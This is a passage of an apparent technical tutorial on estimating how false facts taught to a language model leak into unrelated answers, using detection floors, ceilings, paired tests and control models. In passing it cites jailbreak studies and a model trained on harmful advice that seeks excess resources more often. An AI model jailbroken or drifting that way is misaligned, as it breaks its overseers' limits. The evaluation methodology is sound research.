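2. Pool answers from the original model, the taught model and a comparison model, and shuffle them. Remove anything that shows which model wrote which answer.
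3. Draw random samples separately from the answers that the scorer flagged and those it didn't.
4. Have two people label each answer independently, with the question and the known answer in front of them. Record how often they disagree before they settle on a final label.
5. Report missed leaks and false detections separately, for each kind of question and each answer format.

Hiding which model wrote each answer matters because a reader who knows that an answer came from the taught model will be quicker to see a leak in it. The reader might find a mention of Italian marble suspicious in that model's answer but overlook it in the original model's.

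Sampling the unflagged answers is tedious, since most of them will be fine, but it is the only way to find out what the scorer misses. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 5,000 answers. The readers label 100 of the flagged answers and agree that 85 are contaminated. They also label 400 of the unflagged ones and find 8 leaks. Scaling up gives these estimates:

| | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200) | 170 | 30 |
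| Not flagged (4,800) | 96 | 4,704 |

The judge classifies about 97.5% of all answers correctly, mainly because most answers are clean and easy to classify. It detects only 170 of an estimated 266 contaminated answers (64%), and 15% of its flags are false.

The estimate of missed leaks is also rough, because it rests on eight answers. Its 95% confidence interval is about 40 to 190 missed leaks, so the share of leaks detected could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 80%, before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged answers. Labelling more of the unflagged answers would narrow this range. If the tester changes the list or the judge's instructions because of what the readers found, the new version needs to be checked on a fresh sample.

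## Why a fixed list of checked values gives only a lower bound

A list of taught values misses some contaminated answers, so the share of answers it flags is a minimum, provided that every flag marks a real leak. A tester can also read some of the other wrong answers to set a maximum and estimate where the true share lies between the two.

### Deriving the floor

Suppose a model answers n probe questions and leakage has altered C of the answers. A search for taught values finds D of those C. Then

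D/n = (C/n) × (D/C)

The contamination floor equals the true share of contaminated answers multiplied by the detection share, which is the fraction of those answers detected using the list. Since the detection share can't exceed 1, the floor can't exceed the true share.

A lower bound of 20% is consistent with many true leak rates. Leaks could affect 40% of the model's answers, half of which were detected using the list, or 25%, of which four-fifths were detected. Adding values to the list can only raise the lower bound or leave it unchanged.

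All this assumes that no hit is a coincidence. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the full relationship for medical tests, and it applies here too:

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity is the detection share, and specificity is the share of clean answers that the check leaves unflagged. If specificity is 1, the second term disappears and the share flagged is a floor. Otherwise, the share flagged may be higher than the true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when this happens. Their judges look for correct answers instead of leaks, but the algebra is the same. On average, the share flagged is too high whenever the true share is below

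(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

A list that catches 62% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean answers will overestimate the leak rate when the true rate is below about 2.6%. If the model contaminates 1% of its answers, for example, the list will flag about 1.6% of all answers. When leaks are rare, even a small rate of false flags can therefore make the measured rate too high to be a lower bound.

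Researchers who study how models memorise their training text use the same reasoning. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) searched nine terabytes of web text for 50-token passages that models had produced. The web text didn't contain everything the models had trained on, so the search missed some copied passages. But a passage that long is extremely unlikely to match by chance, so the matches gave a lower bound on memorisation. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that such counts assume the model would not have produced the passage without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complex string.

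Assuming that a match is a leak is less reasonable for a common guess such as "Rome". Suppose that further training makes a model forget where 30 landmarks are, and it now guesses among 100 famous cities. If 20 of those cities are on the list, about six guesses will match by chance. The tester therefore has to show that training on the taught facts caused the matches, as well as remove the false matches that a careful reader would spot. Teaching unusual values, such as Tartu instead of Rome, also helps because a model will seldom guess them. But this may change the leak itself, since Sun and colleagues found that unexpected words spread more.

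### An example with 200 questions

In this invented example, a team teaches a model 20 false landmark locations, each in a different city. They then ask it 200 valid probe questions, one answer each. The results are:

- 26 answers wrongly name a taught city, and the team has confirmed that these are leaks.
- 32 answers are newly wrong in some other way.
- 142 answers are correct.

The contamination floor is 26 out of 200 answers, or 13%. If all 32 other wrong answers were also leaks, 58 answers would be contaminated, so the contamination ceiling is 29%.

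To narrow this range, the team picks 16 of the 32 at random and reads them closely. They trace eight to the taught facts, including one that puts a Paris museum in Italy without naming a city. The other eight are unrelated to the taught facts.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 26 (13%) | 58 (29%) | None yet |
| After reading 16 answers | 34 (17%) | 50 (25%) | 42 (21%) |

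Confirming eight leaks raises the lower bound by eight, and clearing eight answers reduces the upper bound by the same amount. Half of the answers the team read were leaks, so about eight of the 16 unread ones probably are too, which brings the estimate to 42 leaks. The list detected 26 of those 42, or about 62%.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 16 answers. An exact calculation for sampling 16 out of 32 gives a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 22 leaks among the 32. That puts the total between 36 and 48 leaks, or 18% to 24% of all answers, and the detection share between 54% and 72%.

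The estimate also requires a random sample. If the team had read the 16 most suspicious answers instead, the new floor and ceiling would still be valid, but the team couldn't assume that half of the unread answers were leaks. Reading all 32 would remove the need for an estimate, though any answers whose cause the team couldn't determine should still count toward the ceiling but not the floor.

### When the ceiling fails

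The ceiling is valid only if the 142 "correct" answers contain no leaks. Some scorers look for the known answer first and stop when they find it, so they would mark "Paris, or perhaps Rome" as correct. If ten of the 142 answers contained leaks like this, up to 68 answers (34%) could be contaminated, and the 29% ceiling would be too low. The floor would still be valid, but lower than it needed to be.

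The team can avoid this by searching every answer, including the correct ones, for the taught values. They should also check a sample of the correct answers by reading them for leaked details that aren't on the list.

A similar problem arises in research on memorisation. One way to look for memorised text is to give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Another is to check what the model reproduces when prompted by someone without access to the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the first method as giving a loose upper bound on memorisation and the second as giving a loose lower bound.

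But *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* compared the two methods on GPT-Neo 6B, and the upper bound didn't hold. The first method found 5,010 memorised passages. The second found 2,417, including 618 that the first had missed. The paper suggests this may be because the first method considered only one continuation, produced by always choosing the most likely next token.

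### From these answers to other questions

The lower bound can be too low because a leak in one of the collected answers didn't match any value on the list. Reading more of the answers fixes that, but it doesn't help find leaks that would have appeared in answers to questions nobody asked. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the same point about memorisation, since a test that uses only certain prompts can miss what other prompts would have revealed.

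If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger collection, the team can estimate how often the list would find leaks in the whole collection. The Wilson interval is a common way to do this. For an observed share p out of n questions, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 26 hits out of 200, the interval runs from about 9% to 18%. The 13% is therefore a floor for these 200 answers but not for all such questions, because the sample may have contained an unusually large number of leaks. A more defensible floor for the collection is about 9%, the lower end of the interval.

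The simpler, better-known interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works poorly for small samples. With no hits, its width is zero, as if the team had proved there were no leaks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations of language models.

The Wilson interval assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful here. The 200 questions presumably come in groups of ten, one group for each taught fact, and a fact that leaks into one answer may be more likely to leak into others in its group. If answers in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 questions give only as much information as about 105 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)), and the interval widens to about 8% to 21%.

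Another way to calculate the interval, without guessing the correlation, is to draw 20 facts at random with replacement, keep all ten questions for each, recalculate the share of hits, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach, resampling whole scientific papers because comments about the same paper are not independent.

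Asking each question only a few times can also miss leaks, because a leak may appear in only some of the answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes safety tests in which 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failures in three attempts, while a small group of prompts caused most of the failures.

None of these intervals applies if the team deliberately chose vulnerable questions. The 13% is still a floor for those 200 answers, but not for ordinary questions, which may leak far less. The number of hits is more useful here than the percentage. If the questions came from a collection of 10,000, at least 26 of the 10,000, or 0.26%, can leak.

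*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the choice of questions mattered in a published study of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with only one of the requests would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The high rate was accurate for those ten requests but is weak evidence of how often the models break the rules.

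### When the list finds nothing

If a search finds no leaks, its lower bound on contamination is 0%, which is true of any model and therefore uninformative. The useful number is how much leakage the search could have missed.

If the list would detect a leak in a share q of all eligible questions, the probability of no hits in n independent questions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

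q = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 questions, the limit is 1.5%. A higher rate of detectable leakage would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time.

The 1.5% limit applies only to leaks that the list can detect. If the list detects 62% of all leaks, the limit for all leakage is 1.5% / 0.62, or about 2.4%. If it detects only 54%, the bottom of the interval for the detection share, the limit rises to 2.8%. To show that the true rate is below 1%, the team would need about 3 / (0.01 × 0.62), or 484, questions without a hit.

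These figures depend on the detection share being the same across models. The 62% came from a model that leaked heavily and often named the taught cities. A model that leaks less might leak mainly in subtler ways, such as describing a museum's surroundings as Italian. If the list catches only 20% of those leaks, the limit rises to 7.5%.

Zero hits can also mean that the detector isn't working. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*, involving their own company's automated agent for taking food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

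The check included a model judge, which noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the software ignored the judge's comments when deciding whether a conversation had failed. It counted only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, so a statistical limit based on its count of zero failures would have been worthless.

A tester can catch a broken search by writing some leaked answers by hand, mixing them in with the model's real answers and checking that they appear in the final results. This wouldn't show what share of real leaks the search finds, because people tend to write examples they already know how to look for.

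Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes another approach to zero hits. She asks how strongly a clean result favours a low rate over a higher one. Her work is about harmful outputs, but the calculation also fits leakage. For two possible rates of detectable leakage, the ratio of the chances of seeing no hits is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

With 200 questions, a higher rate of 2% and a lower rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.13. A clean result is about eight times as likely under the lower rate, so it is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.90, so a clean result hardly helps to choose between them.

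Asking more questions and using a more sensitive detector both strengthen the evidence. When leaks are rare, doubling the share of leaks the detector catches helps about as much as doubling the number of questions, as long as it doesn't create false flags. Improving the detector may therefore take less work than writing hundreds of new questions.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

A tester who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share it flags to the true share. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula by solving the earlier equation for the true share:

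true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 200-question example, the list has a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 1, so the formula gives 0.13 / 0.62, or 21%. This only reproduces the earlier estimate, because the sensitivity came from the same reading. The formula becomes useful when a check produces false flags, as model judges usually do.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* provides realistic error rates from a test of GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968).

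Suppose a leakage judge had the same error rates and flagged 26 of 200 answers, or 13%. The formula gives a true share of about 11.7%. By the threshold from Lee and colleagues, this judge's raw rate would be too high, on average, whenever the true share was below 20%. Reporting 13% as a lower bound on contamination would therefore be wrong, even though the judge is quite accurate.

The corrected figure is more uncertain than the raw one because the sensitivity and specificity are only estimates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this uncertainty, which runs from about 4% to 19% for these numbers. It is wider than the Wilson interval mostly because there are few labelled examples, so labelling more would narrow it. Rogan and Gladen also proposed an interval, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that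 it performs poorly.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all answers. Rates measured on short answers about landmarks may not hold for long answers about history.

The formula is of little use for a weak detector. If the detector flags contaminated and clean answers equally often, the denominator is zero and there is no solution. For a detector that is only slightly better, the denominator is very small, which magnifies every error in the numerator.

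The formula also can't correct a count of zero. If the specificity is 1 and the detector flags no answers, the formula estimates the true share as zero, however low the detector's sensitivity is. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their quality check. With no flags, the tester needs an upper limit like the ones above, or has to read some answers.

### Combining two detectors

The overlap between the leaks two detectors find gives another estimate of how many leaks both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

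Suppose that the list finds 26 contaminated answers in the example and a judge finds 30, with 20 found by both. The judge found 20 of the list's 26 leaks, or 77%. If it also found 77% of all the leaks, the total is

26 × 30 / 20 = 39

The two detectors found 36 different answers between them, and the method gives an estimate of three more that both missed. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. The formula multiplies the number found only in the first source by the number found only in the second, then divides by the number found in both. For the detectors, 6 × 10 / 20 also gives three.

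If none of the flags is false, the leak rate is at least 18%, based on the 36 flagged answers and no further assumptions. The figure of 39 is an estimate that assumes the two detectors are independent, meaning the judge is equally likely to find a leak whether or not the list found it.

The two detectors are unlikely to find leaks independently, because some leaks are easier for every detector to find. A list and a judge would both catch "The Louvre is in Rome", but both could miss a subtle hint about Italian architecture. Suppose there are 100 contaminated answers, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each detector finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, independently within each group. Each detector finds 50 leaks, and about 41 of these are the same. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, when the true number is 100.

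The 200-question example seems to have a milder version of this problem. The judge found 77% of the leaks that the list had found. It also flagged ten of the other 32 wrong answers. The team estimated from reading that about 16 of the 32 are leaks, so the judge found only about 63% of the leaks that the list had missed. This is why capture-recapture gives 39 leaks while reading gives 42. The reading estimate is preferable because it doesn't assume that the detectors are independent.

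*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports the same difficulty with memorised passages. The researchers considered using capture-recapture to estimate how many passages a model could reproduce, but the estimate was much too low because the model produces some passages far more often than others.

Public health researchers face this problem too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report the case to other registers, so a case missing from one source is more likely to be missing from the others. Two judges built on the same model could have a similar problem, as could a judge whose instructions include the list of taught values.

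The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the team tells the judge to concentrate on answers that don't name a city, because its results will then overlap little with the list's. False flags also raise the estimate because they usually appear in only one detector's results. If five of the judge's 30 flags were false and the list had flagged none of them, the correct calculation would be 26 × 25 / 20, or about 33. The team should remove false flags before calculating the estimate.

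According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, researchers can't directly test whether two sources are independent. The French review recommends using at least three sources, which lets researchers study how the sources depend on each other. In a leakage test, the third source, after the list and the judge, could be a person who reads a random sample of all the answers without seeing what either flagged.

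### Comparing training methods

Suppose that a team wants to choose the training method that leaks less. They teach the same facts with two methods and ask each model the same 200 questions. In this invented case, the team knows the floors but not the true shares:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated answers | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Detection share | 40% | 80% |
| Contamination floor | 24 (12%) | 32 (16%) |

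Method A contaminates 50% more answers than Method B, but it looks safer because its floor is lower. This could happen if Method B makes the model repeat the taught city, while Method A's wide variety of documents spreads related ideas in many different words. Rewriting the training texts to make a specific word spread less, as Sun and colleagues did, could also lower the detection share.

Reporting ceilings as well as floors can prevent a wrong conclusion. Suppose the model trained with Method A gave 70 newly wrong answers, including the hits, and the one trained with Method B gave 44. The true share of leaks is then between 12% and 35% for Method A, and between 16% and 22% for Method B. These ranges overlap, so the team can't yet tell which method leaks less on these questions. To show that Method A leaks more, they would need to raise its floor above 22% by finding 21 more leaks among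 its other 46 wrong answers. Since 36 of those 46 are leaks, reading about 27 of them would probably be enough.

Model judges can cause the same problem, even when their overall accuracy is the same for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each system, yet it reports failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable outputs. For the second system, the corresponding rates are 90% and 30%.

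A similar difference between models reversed a ranking on real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Fiedler compared how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but it was 12.7 points lower according to the raw verdicts of a larger model, Mistral Large.

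Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models made this worse and put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared error rates were wrong for at least one model. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to only about 1.09, barely better than chance. Using the formula with separate error rates avoided that misleading result, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

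Lee and colleagues show that a tester can reuse a judge's error rates if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results are a reason to check that assumption first. For a leakage test, the team should read a random sample of answers from each model and calculate a separate detection share for each. If the judge is nearly useless for one model, the team needs a better judge or more human reading.

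A team comparing two training methods must also count leaks the same way for both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. But the first had 392 attempts at each request, and the researchers graded the most promising response, while the second had one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The team should therefore collect the same number of answers per question from both models.

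## Separating leakage from other effects of training

Suppose a model answered "Paris" when asked where the Louvre is, but gives a different answer after training. The taught fact may have leaked, but training can change answers for other reasons. The model may have forgotten where the Louvre is, or it may guess more readily than before. It may also still be able to answer correctly but write in a new style that makes the answer hard to score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained further on code that could answer a question about the US president and then continue with code, which made the intended answer hard to extract. Similarly, after SDF, some models give a normal answer and then continue with random text or something like a web page.

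Answers also change by chance, because models usually sample them. Even without sampling, an answer can switch back and forth between right and wrong during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models answered up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark correctly at some point in training but incorrectly at the end.

### What each comparison rules out

A tester can narrow down the cause by comparing the taught model with others that differ from it in fewer and fewer ways:

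| Comparison | What it accounts for | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Mistakes the model already made | Chance, or any effect of training |
| The original model, sampled twice | How much answers vary by chance | Any effect of training |
| A model trained on equally many neutral documents | Forgetting and guessing due to further training in general | The format, the topic, or the learning of new facts |
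| A model trained on true facts in the same format | The format, and the topic and novelty if these match too | The falsehood of the facts, or the values taught |
| A model taught different false values for the same facts | Everything the two trainings have in common | The values taught |

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used several of these comparisons to study a different side effect of training, changes in tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model versions twice on the same questions. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although the model had not changed. If two runs of the original model produce leakage scores 3 points apart, a 3-point rise after teaching is weak evidence of a leak.

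The models must also run under the same conditions. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice that was 75% harmful, and trained a comparison model on correct advice. The test measured whether the models would seek more resources or access than a task needed. When both models reasoned before answering, their scores were indistinguishable. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A leak could also appear in only one of these modes, so both are worth testing.

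Kaplan's results for harmful requests show why the original model isn't enough as a baseline. The original model refused 87% of the requests, the model trained on correct advice refused 79%, and the model trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62%. About a third of the 25-point fall from 87% to 62% may therefore have nothing to do with the advice being harmful. However, this test had only 35 questions, and the fall from 87% to 79% is within its margin of error.

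For a test of the Eiffel Tower fact, training the comparison model on true facts about obscure landmarks in other cities would avoid two problems with using documents that correctly place the tower in Paris. First, those documents would train the model to write "Paris", which is also the correct answer for the Louvre, so the comparison model might do unusually well on that question and make the leak look larger than it is. Second, they would teach the model nothing new.

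### Learning new facts can cause errors by itself

Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at unrelated questions, even when the facts are true. The best-known evidence comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2 each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then finetuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the share of unknown facts.

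After 50 passes through the data, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions whose answers the original model had known best, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on such well-known facts. Most of the drop in accuracy came late in training, as the model learned the new facts. When training was stopped at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, the two models scored 95.6% and 98.7%.

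They also fitted a simple equation for accuracy on the whole test:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

The penalty for unknown facts shrank to 3.0 percentage points when the test used kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Learning where places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

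Gekhman and colleagues counted all wrong answers, so these results don't show how often a taught value replaced the correct one. They also tested only one model. They avoided invented facts because these might behave differently from real ones, so the size of the effect may differ for false facts.

Later studies found similar damage in other models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that finetuning on new people quickly degraded a model's knowledge of people it had already learned about, and that mixing old facts into the training only partly helped. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes a version of Gekhman's experiment in which a small Qwen model was trained on a mixture of known and new facts. It then scored 78.0% on known facts that were not in the training data. A copy trained only on known facts scored 95.8%, so finetuning alone did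 not explain the loss.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. If that were the whole explanation, the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests this by teaching models a large number of invented places and the country each is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes.

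This is strong evidence that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. The paper calls all the losses forgetting, but some may be leaks. In its example, a model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece may then place Milan in Greece too.

A comparison model should therefore learn facts that resemble the taught ones. If the taught facts are about famous landmarks and the comparison facts are about objects with random codes, the comparison model will show too little of this interference, and the tester will mistakenly attribute the difference to the false values.

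Dang and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually as they replaced known facts of one kind with new ones, as long as the training data still included some known facts of that kind. When it included none, even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy.

### Exchanging the false values

The closest comparison is a second model that learns the same false facts with different values. One model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the other learns that it is in Madrid. The tester uses the same documents for both, changing only the city and any details that depend on it, such as the river. Here are invented results from asking each model 100 times where the Louvre is:

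| Model | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on neutral documents | 95 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Taught that the tower is in Rome | 70 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Taught that the tower is in Madrid | 71 | 3 | 18 | 8 |

The model taught "Rome" gives that answer 20 times. The model taught "Madrid" gives it only 3 times, despite nearly identical training, so about 17 of the 20 are due to the taught value. The same calculation for "Madrid" gives 18 − 2 = 16. The average is

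½ [(20 − 3) + (18 − 2)] = 16.5

or about 16.5 leaked answers in every 100. Averaging the two directions also helps if one city is a more common guess than the other.

This design also corrects for chance matches, which occur when a model forgets where landmarks are and happens to guess a city on the list of taught values. A second model taught different cities for the same landmarks should match the first model's list by chance about as often, so the tester can subtract the second model's matches from the first's.

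The two values should be about equally common and equally surprising, since surprising words tend to spread more. They should also be unrelated. Florence would be a poor alternative to Rome, because a model taught "Florence" might give more Italian answers in general and place the Louvre in Rome. The tester would then subtract leaks as if they were coincidences.

Exchanging values can't show why the taught models each give eight "other" answers while the model trained on neutral documents gives two. Learning that one Paris landmark is elsewhere may have made the models doubt where the others are, which would be a leak, or learning any new fact about a landmark may have had the same effect. The exchange cancels any effect the two false facts share, so the 16.5 is a lower bound on the leakage. To investigate the shared effect, the tester needs the comparison model trained on unfamiliar true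 facts.

### A test with false facts and separate control sets

*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the comparison. The post used SDF to teach three false facts to Llama 3 models with about three billion and eight billion weights (3B and 8B). The facts were wrong instructions for baking cakes (40,000 training documents), the 2024 discovery of an invented dwarf planet (60,000), and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are (80,000).

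The study used its classifier to score each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true) based on the model's internal activity rather than its written answers. The study built the classifier by subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. A new statement's score depends on how far its activity points in the resulting direction.

For each fact, the author prepared 20 downstream statements, which the fact should make more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated statements. For the dwarf planet, a downstream statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. An unrelated one was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. These are the average changes in score:

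| Taught fact | Statements | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | The fact itself | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| | Downstream | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| | Negated | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | The fact itself | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| | Downstream | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| | Negated | 0 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | The fact itself | +0.21 | +0.54 |
| | Downstream | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| | Negated | −0.22 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, each fact spread to the downstream statements, but the scores for unrelated statements also changed. In the larger model, the scores for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but only the mathematics fact clearly spread. This suggests that the larger model had less leakage but also fewer of the intended effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similarly narrow effect of SDF on other topics, such as factory farming. SDF changed a model's sentiment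 on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones.

The author also measured the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements, using 40 statements split roughly evenly between the two. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake facts, 0.73 after the planet facts and 0.67 after the mathematics facts. To check whether the falsehood of these facts caused the drop, the author trained the same model on three other datasets. The gap stayed at 0.88 after conversations about booking trips and was 0.89 after ordinary assistant conversations, but it fell to 0.75 after maths problems.

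The paper concludes that false facts specifically make truth and falsehood harder to separate, though it acknowledges that a change of domain can do so too. The maths result makes the first claim doubtful, because the maths problems did about as much damage as the false facts. There was no comparison with synthetic documents about true facts, so the cause could be the documents' format rather than their falsehood.

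The sets of statements are also small. If a leak affected 5% of all unrelated statements, a set of 20 would contain no affected statements 36% of the time. If changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change across 20 statements would have a margin of error of about 0.09, larger than several of the changes in the table. The classifier may also partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, since the 3B model scored 0.94 for the invented planet and 0.68 for the mathematics claim before any training. Finally, a changed score doesn't show that the model would write a different answer.

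### Comparing answers question by question

Total scores can hide changes because gains and losses cancel out. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare each answer before training with the answer to the same question afterwards. Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| | Correct after teaching | Wrong after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 152 | 28 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 8 |

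Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, or from 180 correct answers to 164. This net drop of 16 combines 28 answers that went from right to wrong with 12 that went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Harmon and colleagues point out that if a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both times, 25% of its answers will go from right to wrong.

Not all 28 answers that the taught model lost should be counted as leaks. Suppose the comparison model loses 16 of the same 180 correct answers, including nine of the 28. Then the taught model alone loses 19 answers, and the comparison model alone loses seven. The difference of 12 answers, or 6.7% of the 180, is the additional loss associated with the taught material.

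Matching the answers also makes the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between models A and B on the same n questions as

√[(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n]

The covariance is positive when both models tend to get the same questions wrong, and subtracting it reduces the error. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the additional loss runs from about 1% to 12%. If the tester treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval would run from just below 0% to 13%, and the result would be inconclusive.

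*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) applies McNemar's test to paired results like these. The test uses only the questions on which the two models differ. If both models were equally likely to lose an answer, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 7 would happen about 3% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to three or more models.

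These calculations again treat the questions as independent, although several may concern the same taught fact. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. As for a single model, the tester can resample the taught facts, each with all its questions, while keeping both models' answers to each question together.

Kaplan also calculates that the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error in the example is 2.8 points, so the test would often miss an additional loss smaller than about 8 points. Halving that limit would take about four times as many groups of related questions.

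### Repeating the training

A result can depend on the particular training run, and asking more questions doesn't reveal how much. Each run has a seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the documents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares runs that differ only in their seeds. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the variation between runs was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error from the choice of questions. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs on the same data gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. But when Kaplan repeated the training on entirely harmful advice, the two results were only 0.3 points apart.

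A tester should train several pairs of models, each pair with its own seed, and calculate the difference within each pair. Suppose five pairs show additional losses of 6.7, 3.1, 8.2, 5.0 and 7.0 points. The average is 6.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 8.5. This interval covers variation between training runs on these questions, but not uncertainty about how the results would differ on other questions. If the pairs compare exchanged values, the tester can also randomly assign cities to landmarks in each pair, so that the result doesn't depend on one combination, such as the Eiffel Tower and Rome.

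## Detecting leakage that no list of values anticipates

A model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might place the Louvre in Florence, start to treat imaginary rivers as real, or become more likely to give harmful advice. A search for "Rome" would miss all of these changes, and so would the priming score, which tracks only the taught word. Measures that don't rely on the taught value compare the model before and after teaching. They look at the probabilities it gives to all possible next words, which things it treats as real, its internal activity or its general behaviour. These measures can detect many more kinds of change, but it is harder to show that the taught fact caused the changes.

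### Comparing all the possible next words

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(w) is the probability that the original model gives to the next word w, and q(w) is the probability after teaching, then

D = Σ p(w) ln[p(w) / q(w)]

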